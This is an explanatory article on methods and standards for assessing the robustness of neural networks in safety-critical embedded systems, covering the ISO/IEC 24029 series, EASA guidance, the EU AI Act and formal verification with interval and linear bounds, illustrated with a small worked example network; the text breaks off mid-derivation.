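# Methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks in safety-critical embedded systems

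## What robustness means for a neural network inside a machine

The robustness of a neural network is its ability to keep performing well when its inputs, its surroundings or the hardware it runs on change. It matters most in safety-critical embedded systems. An embedded system is a computer that forms a fixed part of a larger machine, such as a car, an aircraft, a medical device or an industrial robot, and it is safety-critical if a wrong or late output can hurt someone. Manufacturers of such machines have long had to justify their software to regulators, and they have established methods for doing so. These methods suit neural networks poorly because nobody writes the rules that a network follows. Engineers choose its structure, and a training procedure then sets its numerical parameters from examples.

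Engineers assess robustness with statistical, formal and empirical methods, which produce different kinds of results. Before using any of them, an engineer has to decide what the network should withstand, for which inputs, and what counts as a correct output.

### What a network computes

The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (TR 24029-1, 2021) describes a neural network as simple processing elements joined by weighted links. Each element, or neuron, typically multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a non-linear function. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

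Two such neurons are enough for a complete network that anyone can check with a pencil. It takes inputs x1 and x2, computes two intermediate values h1 and h2, and produces one output y:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

y = h1 − h2

The inputs x1 and x2 could be two scaled sensor readings, with the network reporting "obstacle ahead" whenever y exceeds 0.3. With x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.3, h1 is 0.8, h2 is 0.2 and y is 0.6. If there is an obstacle, the answer is correct as long as y stays above 0.3.

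Networks in real machines work the same way but have more neurons. A much-studied example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a network with seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The network scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn, and the system chooses the one with the highest score.

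### The chain around the network

A neural network inside a machine is one of several connected components. A sensor takes a measurement, preprocessing software turns it into the numerical format the network requires, the network computes its output, decision logic converts that output into a command, and an actuator, such as a brake or a control surface, carries out the command.

EASA's *Concept Paper*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning in aviation, examines a real chain of this sort, a visual landing system from the company Daedalean. A camera on the aircraft's nose films the view ahead. Conventional software prepares the image, a neural network finds the runway and its geometry in a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, and more conventional software tracks and filters the results over time. A cockpit display shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from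 the intended glide path. Other functions monitor the camera and the image, enable or disable the output, and signal when the pilot should abandon the landing.

In this version, the chain ends at a display and a human flies the aircraft. According to EASA's analysis, the system could still contribute to failures in the "hazardous" class, and connecting it to an autopilot would make more severe failures possible. The same network could be used in both cases, but the robustness it needs depends on what receives its output, as does the damage from a given mistake. For example, a filter can smooth over one bad frame more easily than a long run of them.

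Neural networks were introduced into collision avoidance to save memory. The original ACAS Xu logic was a table of scores that took up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it out by a factor of 180 still left 600 million numbers, which needed more than 2 gigabytes. Modern chips hold that easily, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted something that would run on older, approved computers. Julian and his co-authors estimated that this required less than 120 megabytes, and their network took 2.4 megabytes. The constraint has eased only somewhat. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report that the latest variants of one flight management computer have 512 megabytes of working memory.

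The network achieved this saving by only approximating the table. Even with a training method designed to preserve the table's choices, it reproduced the turning advice in 90 to 94 per cent of cases. It did better than the table on most measures in simulated encounters, so a disagreement is not always a mistake. But a wrong advisory could send the aircraft towards the intruder, as Christensen and colleagues point out.

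Many embedded networks run on microcontrollers, which are single-chip computers. *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025) describes these as often having just hundreds of kilobytes of memory, clock speeds of 40 to 400 megahertz and power budgets in milliwatts. A typical microcontroller has about 128 kilobytes of working memory and 1 megabyte of flash storage, according to *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025). The network's intermediate results have to fit in the working memory and its program in the flash storage.

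Time is just as limited. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) measured single computations on microcontrollers that took from about 0.1 to 3.8 seconds. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.4 metres in the shorter time and 53 in the longer, so a correct answer can arrive too late to be useful. Developers usually shrink a network to fit the chip, so the network in the machine differs somewhat from the one they trained.

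### A definition with a wide reach

TR 24029-1 defines robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain "its level of performance under any circumstances". According to a note to the definition, the report deals mainly with changes in input data, but the wording is deliberately broad enough to include hardware failure.

No machine can be guaranteed to perform under "any circumstances". EASA asks for performance under "all foreseeable conditions", which an engineer can at least try to list, though people may argue after any accident about which conditions should have been foreseen.

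The hardware note is also contentious. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, observe that the international quality model for AI systems lists robustness and fault tolerance as separate properties, and places hardware and software faults under fault tolerance. They conclude that the relation between the two properties still needs clarifying. For an embedded system, the broad reading of robustness, which includes hardware faults, seems better because a faulty memory chip can endanger a passenger even when the input image is fine.

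Robustness also differs from correctness. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft of part 3 of the same series, distinguishes performance, which is how well the system works in typical conditions, from robustness, which is how that performance holds up in unusual ones. A collision avoidance network that always output "clear of conflict" would be consistent but useless, because it would never warn of a collision.

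### Four kinds of change

A perturbation is a change to the network's input or to the conditions in which the input arises. Natural perturbations, such as fog, glare, sensor noise and a slightly rotated camera, occur without anyone designing them. In their survey, Wang and colleagues group resistance to them under "corruption robustness".

An adversarial input, by contrast, is one that someone has deliberately altered to make the network fail, often so slightly that a person would hardly notice. EASA compares it to an optical illusion for the model, and gives the example of an attacker who projects images onto a runway so that a landing system warns the pilot of an object that is not there. Some standards treat natural corruption as a safety issue and adversarial input as a security issue. Researchers often ignore this distinction, with some reason, because the network receives only numbers,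 which have the same effect whoever produced them.

Distribution shift, in which the mix of inputs in use differs from the mix in training, is subtler because no single input need look odd. The draft part 3 describes a speech recogniser that was built for equal numbers of men and women but then serves 80 per cent men, and its measured performance changes for that reason alone. Similarly, a pedestrian detector might miss one person in 1,000 by day and one in 100 by night. If a tenth of its encounters happened at night, it would miss 1.9 people in every 1,000. In delivery vans that meet 60 per cent of their pedestrians after dark, it would miss 6.4, even though every scene may resemble one that the developers tested.

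A hardware fault corrupts the network's computation, not its input. In the small network, the weight on x2 in the formula for h1 is +1. Computers commonly store the sign of such a number in a single bit. If that bit flips, the weight becomes −1, h1 drops from 0.8 to 0.2, and y falls from 0.6 to 0, well below the threshold. The distinction between hardware faults and natural perturbations is not always sharp. A scratched lens is damaged hardware, but the network receives a blurred picture, so an engineer would test for it as blur.

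### Domain of use

No network works on every input, so a statement about robustness must specify which inputs it covers. The international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023) calls the set of possible inputs the domain and requires developers to describe it by clearly defined attributes. The domain of use is the bounded set of inputs and conditions the system is meant to handle. For the landing system, the attributes include altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day, weather, and the brightness and contrast of the image.

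Developers can easily leave an attribute off such a list. EASA uses the term "novelty" for data that lies inside the domain as written but would have fallen outside it if the developers had thought of one more attribute. For instance, if the list covers weather and time of day but not the runway surface, a runway under fresh snow would count as inside the domain.

The size of the domain is a further difficulty. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of different images has about 1.9 million digits. Nearly all of them are noise, and nobody has a formula that picks out the ones that show a runway. The domain of ACAS Xu is much easier to define, because each of its seven inputs is a physical quantity and an engineer can write down its sensible range.

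### Local and global robustness

Local robustness concerns the inputs close to one given input. A network F is locally robust at an input x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. Here F(x) is the network's decision, such as a label, ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single input value, and ε, the perturbation radius, is the largest change allowed. The standard's example uses rotation instead. If the network correctly labels a photograph as a car, it should also label every version rotated by up to 5 degrees as a car. The weakness of local robustness is that a guarantee for one photograph does not extend to other photographs.

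Global robustness is a property that holds for all inputs in the domain of use, and the literature has no agreed formula for it. Requiring local robustness at every input cannot work, as the survey explains with an argument from Leino and co-authors. Any classifier that gives more than one answer has a boundary between its answers, and inputs lie arbitrarily close to it on both sides. In the small network, for example, y is 0.301 at x1 = 0.1 and x2 = 0.201. Lowering x2 by 0.002 reduces y to 0.299, which flips the verdict.

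Researchers have proposed two ways around the problem. One limits how much the output values may change for any small change in input, without requiring the label to stay the same. The other allows the network to give no answer near a decision boundary, which works better in machines that can hand over to a pilot or a backup system. Engineers find global properties easiest to state when the inputs have physical meaning. A requirement such as "if the intruder is beyond this distance and moving away, advise clear of conflict" makes sense for ACAS Xu, but has no obvious equivalent for a network whose inputs are pixels.

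### Stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability

Part 2 of the series lists four properties that a developer can require of a network over a domain, and notes that others may emerge. One of them, stability, is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs vary. Stability is required of any classifier whose decision should stay the same across a range of conditions, as in the rotated car example.

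Sensitivity is how much the output varies, and it suits networks that produce a quantity instead of a label. A developer might require that the runway position computed by a landing system shift by no more than a few pixels as the brightness moves through its permitted range. The terminology is inconsistent. EASA uses "stability of the model" to mean that a small change in input produces only a small change in output, which is closer to a limit on sensitivity in the standard's terms. A note in the standard describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", which appears to contradict the standard's own definition.

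Relevance concerns which inputs drive the output. A network that recognises vehicles might reasonably depend on the pixels that show the wheels, but less reasonably on those that show the road behind them. Because experts may disagree about which rankings of the inputs are acceptable, the standard recommends a procedure, such as a vote, for deciding. Relevance therefore depends more on human judgement than the other three do, but assessing it can reveal a network that gets correct answers by relying on the wrong inputs.

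The fourth property, reachability, concerns whether a machine under the network's control can ever get from a given set of starting states into a forbidden one, such as a collision between two aircraft. In a collision-avoidance system, each piece of advice changes the flight path, which changes the network's next input. Checking outputs one at a time is therefore not enough, and the analysis must follow the machine and its surroundings over time. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) examines reachability for a version of ACAS Xu with 45 small networks totalling about 3 megabytes, and notes that no proof had yet ruled out a collision for every possible starting position. The analysis also requires a model of how the aircraft move, and errors in that model can make the result wrong.

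### Why code coverage says little

The standard way for software engineers to judge whether they have tested enough is to measure coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests have executed. Coverage is informative for ordinary software because the programmer has put different behaviour into different branches, so an untested branch may hide a mistake.

A network's weights determine its behaviour, and nearly every input runs through the same few lines of multiplication and addition. *DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced an early tool for testing networks, reports that ten randomly chosen inputs achieved 100 per cent code coverage in each of its test networks. In the small network, the single input (0.5, 0.3) executes every line. Adding (−0.5, −0.3), which drives both h1 and h2 to zero, covers both branches of each max function. These two tests achieve full line and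 branch coverage but don't show what the network does at any other input.

Aviation's stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. It is not a useful measure for neural networks because, according to *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018), full coverage is either trivial or intractable, depending on the non-linear function. Networks built on the smooth function tanh have no branches to cover. With ReLU, each neuron is a branch, so 100 neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of on and off.

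Researchers have tried to improve the measure by counting neurons instead of lines. *DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate. The same ten inputs never took it above 34 per cent, which seemed more realistic. However, *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) reports from earlier work that testers can easily find a set of inputs that activates every neuron while the network remains open to trivial adversarial examples. In the small network, the single input (0.5, 0.3) activates both neurons.

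Finer coverage measures have done no better. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared the coverage of 200 test sets, each of 1,000 images, with the share of adversarial images they contained. A useful measure should rise with that share, but one modelled on MC/DC tended to fall, with a correlation of −0.54. The experiment was small and used only one image classifier, but five simpler measures had also shown no clear positive link. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) found that a leading successor violates basic principles of coverage, including that adding a test should never lower the score and that the order of the tests should not matter.

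### How large can ε be?

Counting lines or neurons therefore doesn't tell an engineer what they want to know about the small network. For inputs of 0.5 and 0.3, its output y is 0.6, and the answer is correct as long as y is above 0.3. If each input can drift up or down by at most ε, independently of the other, the permitted inputs fill a square centered on (0.5, 0.3) with sides of length 2ε.

A single point is easy to check. If both inputs fall by 0.1, h1 becomes 0.6, h2 stays at 0.2 and y is 0.4, which is still correct. For ε = 0.1, this checks one corner of the square and leaves infinitely many other points unchecked. How large can ε become before some point in the square lowers y to 0.3?

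## What standards and technical reports ask for

ISO/IEC 24029-2 distinguishes two ways of stating a stability requirement. In the closed form, the variation must stay below a set threshold. The open-ended form involves finding the largest region in which the output stays the same, such as how large ε can become for the small network. Before the network goes into a machine, the developer must also decide how large ε needs to be. The standards don't set that number, but they describe how to choose it and what evidence to collect, and in a few cases a law obliges the manufacturer to do so.

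### What expert consensus is worth

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write most of these documents through a joint committee on AI. National standards bodies send experts to the committee and comment and vote on its drafts. An International Standard contains requirements, which use the word "shall", and recommendations, which use "should". A technical specification can also contain requirements, usually on a subject too unsettled for a full standard. A technical report contains only information. All of these documents are voluntary, so their requirements apply only to companies that claim to comply or whose customers or government insist on it.

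Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than an experiment. It shows that people who build and check these systems consider a procedure sensible, and it gives manufacturers and regulators a shared vocabulary. Testing whether the procedure prevents accidents would require comparing machines that went through it with machines that did not, which drafting committees don't do. Committees also miss mistakes, such as the note on sensitivity in 24029-2 that appears to contradict the definition above it.

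Outsiders have trouble checking how the experts reached agreement. ISO charges 67 Swiss francs for the 16-page draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how European AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Standards and technical reports are most believable when they describe the limits of current methods. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 states that tests are unlikely to cover enough of the possible inputs to guarantee anything about performance, and that mathematical validation usually needs approximations because networks are so large. The committee responsible for the report includes AI companies, so it has little reason to exaggerate these limits.

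### Six steps

TR 24029-1 sets out a typical workflow for an assessment. Applied to the small network, it could go like this:

1. **State the goals.** The engineer decides which properties matter, how to measure them and what counts as a pass. Here the network must report the obstacle at (0.5, 0.3) whenever each reading drifts by at most 0.1. The measure is the lowest value of y, which has to stay above 0.3.
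2. **Plan the tests.** The engineer chooses methods, data and edge cases, and writes a protocol that covers the reasons for the tests, their design, the analysis and the record-keeping. Suppose the plan is to try the four corners of the square.
3. **Conduct the tests.** They can take place in the real world, in simulation or in both. The four corners give y = 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8.
4. **Analyse the outcome** with the measure from step 1. The lowest y is 0.4.
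5. **Interpret the result.** The network passed at all four corners, but the goal covers every point in the square.
6. **Decide whether the network has met the goal.** Four points cannot settle that, so the engineer goes back to step 2 and plans a proof.

The return loop lets the engineer repair a poor test plan, as in this case. It also lets a developer add goals or change the measure after a disappointing result, and the developer could keep changing the measure until the network passed. Medical researchers guard against the same temptation by publicly registering their plans before the first patient enrols. The workflow's protocol is modelled on a clinical investigation plan, but the workflow has no public register.

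### Three families of method

TR 24029-1 sorts the methods into three families according to the kind of question they answer.

Statistical methods measure performance on a specified dataset and compare it with a target. For the small network, an engineer might count how many obstacles it misses in 10,000 recorded pairs of readings, then add noise to the readings and count again. Formal methods use mathematical proof to establish whether a property holds everywhere in a domain, for example whether any point in the square brings y down to 0.3. With empirical methods, people try the system in particular scenarios and judge whether it behaves acceptably. An engineer could mount the two sensors on a cart, drive it towards a wall and see whether the warning comes in time.

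Statistical and empirical methods both rely on observation, but the report distinguishes them by whether someone else can reproduce the result. Anyone who runs the statistical test with the same network and the same 10,000 pairs will count the same number of misses, but the cart's performance in the empirical test depends on the floor, the light and the engineer's idea of "in time". The report therefore considers it usually necessary to use both.

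Adversarial testing, in which a program searches for the input that most disrupts the network, fits this division less neatly. The search does not draw a representative sample, and failing to find a harmful input does not prove that the network is robust. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 includes adversarial testing under statistical methods because an engineer can report the share of inputs for which the search caused a failure.

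None of the families of methods measures robustness as a whole. The report treats their results as partial indicators that an assessor has to combine, but gives no formula for combining them. CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrical standards, adopted the report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023).

### From inception to retirement

Parts 2 and 3 of the series spread this work over the life of the system. Part 2, on formal methods, is a published standard. Part 3, on statistical methods, is a draft that ISO lists as under development, so its requirements may change. Its public comment and voting stage closed on 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry for ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3.

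The draft covers seven stages, starting with inception, when the developer has only an idea of what the system should do but must specify the perturbations the network should withstand. The draft recommends working from the top down, by breaking the intended domain into parts, such as weather, lighting and road conditions for a self-driving car. Later the developer can also work from the bottom up, by collecting failures from the field and looking for kinds of perturbation that nobody had listed.

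During design and development, the developer describes the data, including its ranges, expected distribution, gaps and noise. Any new risks found need their own thresholds. In Part 2, formal analysis begins at this stage, with identifying the features that the network recognises and checking how well it separates its classes.

Most of the measurement takes place during verification and validation. The draft requires the developer to test each perturbation separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations, since a camera that works in fog and at dusk may not work in fog at dusk. The developer must also judge each part of the domain against its own threshold, so that good results on dry roads cannot hide bad ones on wet roads. At this stage, part 2 has engineers apply proofs to parts of the input domain and measure the impact of perturbations.

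Deployment often changes the network, because the target chip may compute with less precise numbers or in a different order. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The draft recommends statistical checks that the converted network still meets its thresholds, and those checks must account for lower precision and changes in order where they apply.

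Once the system is in use, the operator must regularly collect representative data and test the network against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. A network that continues to learn must meet the thresholds on both the old and the new data. A formal re-evaluation repeats the original verification and records how the network and its domain have changed. The draft recommends a final assessment at retirement, mainly to help whoever designs the replacement. Part 2 has no separate clauses for inception, re-evaluation or retirement.

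Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, give a good reason for repeating proofs and validations. Developers often further train a network that someone else has trained, to suit their own task. This changes the network's weights and behaviour, so the earlier proofs and validations no longer apply.

The draft's most consequential rule is that the developer must set thresholds before the assessment and justify them in writing, based on the task, the domain, the circumstances of use and existing good practice. If the measured drop in performance, share of failed tests or probability of failure is below its threshold, the system "shall be considered robust" in that respect. The draft gives no values for these thresholds.

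### Grading AI in safety functions

How much evidence a network needs depends on what it does in the machine. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unchanged national edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, proposes a way to grade this. Functional safety engineering deals with functions, such as an emergency stop, that bring a machine into a safe state or keep it there. Its established standards mostly do not cover AI, and some forbid it.

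TR 5469 classifies the technology and its use separately. A component is Class I if engineers can develop and review it with existing functional safety standards. It is Class II if those standards are not enough but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently, and Class III if they cannot identify such methods. One product can contain components of different classes. For example, the software library that multiplies a network's weights may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

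The usage level describes how close the AI is to the safety function:

- **A1 and A2:** the AI operates inside the safety-related system. At A1 it can make automated decisions. At A2 it cannot, as when it only runs diagnostics.
- **B1 and B2:** engineers use the AI only while developing the system. The two levels again differ in whether automated decisions are possible.
- **C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by making a robot trigger its emergency stop more often.
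- **D:** the AI is so well separated from the safety function that it cannot affect it.

If the small network applies the brakes by itself, its level is A1. The landing system from the previous section, which shows its output to a pilot, is arguably A2, and connecting it to the autopilot would move it to A1.

According to the report, the risk-reduction concepts in existing standards can be used for Class I components and for any component at level D. Class II components at the other levels need additional requirements suited to the case. The report states that no adequate methods were known for Class III components at levels A to C when it was published in 2024. It also assumes that AI at these levels stops learning before entering service.

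The small network could qualify as Class I, since a reviewer can read its three formulas like ordinary code. A camera network with millions of weights cannot be Class I, and it is Class II only if its developer has methods that demonstrate the necessary properties. Better ways of assessing robustness could therefore move a network from Class III to Class II without any change to the network.

TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series of technical specifications with the same title, will add them. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN, part 1 will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that guard AI, and for AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The comment period on a committee draft of part 3, which gives examples, ended on 11 April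 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité, showed the series as still in development in July.

### Cars and aircraft

For the car industry, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in late 2024. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers the whole life cycle, including safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, and testing. It treats the results as evidence for an assurance argument, a reasoned case that the complete system is safe, so a carmaker that follows it must explain why a robustness result matters for the safety of the car. The specification also covers how to apply ISO 26262, the industry's main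 functional safety standard, to AI. It is voluntary, though suppliers may find it in their contracts.

Shortly before ISO/PAS 8800 came out, Ullrich and colleagues judged that automotive standards lagged behind general AI standards in recognising how much a system's behaviour depends on data. The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 addresses part of that criticism.

In aviation, a manufacturer needs the regulator's approval before an aircraft can fly, and EASA's Concept Paper gives applicants non-binding guidance on what the agency expects. It asks them to verify the stability and robustness of the trained model, including in adverse conditions, and then to do the same for the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on a first set of rules for trustworthy AI (Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07), which would formally include these expectations in European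 aviation regulation.

In 2019, EUROCAE, a European body for aviation electronics standards, and its American partner, SAE International, began work on a joint industry process standard, designated ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. It covers how a company develops a machine-learning component and shows that it is fit for approval, from the data and the model to the finished implementation. Once a regulator accepts such a standard as a means of compliance, an applicant must either follow it or persuade the regulator that a different method is as good.

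### Article 15 and its missing standard

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It covers adversarial inputs under cybersecurity. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The article sets no numerical threshold and prescribes no test.

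Under the EU AI Act, an AI system counts as high-risk if, among other things, it is a safety component of certain regulated products. However, the Act's 2024 text leaves cars and civil aircraft under the existing sector laws and obliges the European Commission to take requirements such as Article 15 into account when it makes new rules under those laws. EASA's rulemaking therefore matters more to an aircraft manufacturer than Article 15 does.

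The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A 2026 amendment postponed both dates, partly because the supporting standards were late.

If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirement. The Commission's request includes standards for accuracy and for robustness, according to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for volunteer experts. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality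 management.

Luxembourg's July list of pending standards contained no part on robustness. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the project for a separate robustness part, EN 18229-5, began on 4 August 2026, as did the project for a companion part on accuracy. Another DIN entry still has the title "Accuracy and robustness" for part 2 of the framework, although its abstract now concerns transparency. This suggests that the committee moved the subject into new parts, so the experts may have had earlier work to build on. For cybersecurity, CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) went out to national members for comment in May.

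European standards take six years on average, and the Commission wants to cut this to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). A project that started in August 2026 would finish in 2032 at the old pace and in 2030 at the new one, in either case after the rules apply, though legal deadlines may speed this project up. If standards are not ready, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications". Without a standard or common specifications, a provider has to argue directly from the wording of Article 15 that its level of robustness is "appropriate".

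| Document | Status | Whom it binds | Robustness evidence it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Published 2021 | Nobody; it informs | A mix of statistical, formal and empirical results under a written protocol |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published 2023 | Companies that claim compliance | Proofs of stated properties over a defined domain |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Draft; voting closed April 2026 | Nobody yet | Measurements against thresholds set and justified beforehand |
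| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published 2024 | Nobody; it informs | Depends on technology class and usage level |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development, July 2026 | Nobody yet | Requirements for AI in and around safety functions |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | Companies that adopt it or accept it by contract | Test results that support a safety argument for the vehicle |
| EASA guidance and proposed rules | Guidance 2024; consultation opened November 2025 | Guidance binds nobody; final rules would apply to applicants for approval | Stability and robustness of the trained model and of the version on the aircraft |
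| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Work began 2019 | Nobody by itself; a regulator can accept it as a means of compliance | Records of the development process and verification |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law; high-risk rules apply from December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems; cars and aircraft only indirectly | An "appropriate level" of robustness, with no prescribed test |
| EN 18229-5 | Project began August 2026 | Voluntary; would give a presumption of conformity once harmonised | Not yet settled |

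### Who should choose the threshold?

One argument for letting developers set thresholds is that machines differ. If one manufacturer's sensors drift by 0.1 and another's by 0.2, the same small network may suit the first machine but not the second. With a drift of 0.2, the readings can become 0.5 and 0.1, so the network outputs y = 0.2 and misses the obstacle. TR 24029-1 calls the evaluation of robustness "case-specific" for this sort of reason. A universal ε would also lack a consistent meaning, since it might refer to pixel brightness in one network and the distance to another aircraft in the next. Fixed numbers also go out of date quickly in a fast-moving field, and developers tend to optimise for whatever number is in the standard.

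However, the developer profits if the network passes, so it should not choose the pass mark alone. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses one person in 1,000 by day and one in 100 by night, so that its detection rate falls by 0.9 percentage points, from 99.9 to 99.0 per cent. Under the draft's rule, a developer who had set a threshold of one percentage point could call the detector robust to darkness. Another developer, who had decided that misses must not more than double, would have to reject it because they rise tenfold. Both could comply with the draft if they recorded their reasons, but a customer who saw only the word "robust" would not know which criterion had been used.

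A developer who sets no threshold at inception must define one during design, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". This is reasonable for a new task when nobody knows what is achievable, but it weakens the safeguard of setting a threshold in advance, because the developer can see roughly how well the network performs before deciding how well it needs to perform.

Older safety standards show that it is possible to set numerical limits on failure. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, defines four safety integrity levels. For a safety function in continuous use, they range from fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours to fewer than one in 100 million. The same levels apply to chemical plants and railway signals because they limit failures of the whole safety function and let engineers choose the components. This precedent applies only partly to neural networks,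 because engineers calculate these rates for hardware that fails at random. For mistakes in software, IEC 61508 prescribes development techniques instead, and a network that gives the same wrong answer whenever it receives the same input is more like faulty software than worn-out hardware.

The argument for the developer's discretion is convincing for ε but much less so for how much harm the public should accept. A regulator could set a limit on missed pedestrians per million encounters, and the developer could then work out what the network must withstand to stay within it. Someone independent could approve the result before testing starts. TR 24029-1 already allows "relevant stakeholders" to approve the criteria but does not require it. Deriving the criteria would be difficult because engineers have no accepted way to convert a tolerable accident rate into a value of ε, so the approver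 would still have to rely on judgement.

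## Mathematical proof of robustness

Testing the four corners of the square did not settle whether some other point in it lowers the small network's output y to 0.3. A proof can settle this because it covers every point in the square. For ε = 0.1, the proof takes two lines of algebra, but for a camera network, many minutes of computation on a powerful graphics card may not produce one. The same methods apply to both networks, so the small one can illustrate how they work and where they lose precision.

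### A statement about every point

For the small network, the engineer wants to prove this:

for all x1, x2 with |x1 − 0.5| ≤ ε and |x2 − 0.3| ≤ ε: y > 0.3

A classifier computes a score for each label and chooses the label with the highest score. If the correct label for an image x is c, the earlier definition of local robustness becomes:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, and for every other label j: s_c(x′) − s_j(x′) > 0

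Here s_c and s_j are the scores of labels c and j. Both statements concern the minimum of a quantity over a box of inputs. A verifier, a program designed to prove or disprove such statements, can compute a lower bound on that quantity or search for an input that violates the property.

According to ISO/IEC 24029-2, a formal method can end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound verifier can lead engineers to deploy a dangerous network, while an incomplete one only wastes their time.

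### Interval bounds

The simplest method carries a lowest and a highest possible value through the network, one operation at a time. With ε = 0.1, x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x2 between 0.2 and 0.4. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. x1 + x2 lies between 0.6 and 1.0, so h1 does too.
2. x1 − x2 lies between 0 and 0.4, so h2 does too.
3. y = h1 − h2 is at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and at most 1.0 − 0 = 1.0.

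The threshold of 0.3 is inside that range, so the result is inconclusive. The figure of 0.2 is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest h1, which occurs at x1 = 0.4, with the highest h2, which occurs at x1 = 0.6. One sensor cannot give both readings at once, but the method does not track that h1 and h2 depend on the same x1.

Interval bounds are sound, because the true output always lies inside the calculated range, but they are not complete. In general they give y a lower bound of 0.6 − 4ε, so for this network they prove the property only when ε is below 0.075. Their advantage is speed, since they take little more work than running the network twice. In a deep network, however, the ranges tend to widen at every layer until they are too wide to be useful.

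### Linear bounds

A more precise method keeps each neuron's value as a formula in the inputs. At ε = 0.1, neither x1 + x2 nor x1 − x2 can be negative, so both max functions leave their inputs unchanged:

y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2

Since x2 is at least 0.2, y is at least 0.4. This proves the property for ε = 0.1.

For larger ε, x1 − x2 can be negative, and h2 is no longer a straight-line function of the inputs. The verifier then encloses the bend between straight lines. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, max(0, z) never rises above the line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins its two end points. At ε = 0.12, z = x1 − x2 ranges from −0.04 to 0.44, so h2 is at most 0.917·(x1 − x2 + 0.04). Substituting this into y = h1 − h2 gives

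y ≥ 0.083·x1 + 1.917·x2 − 0.037

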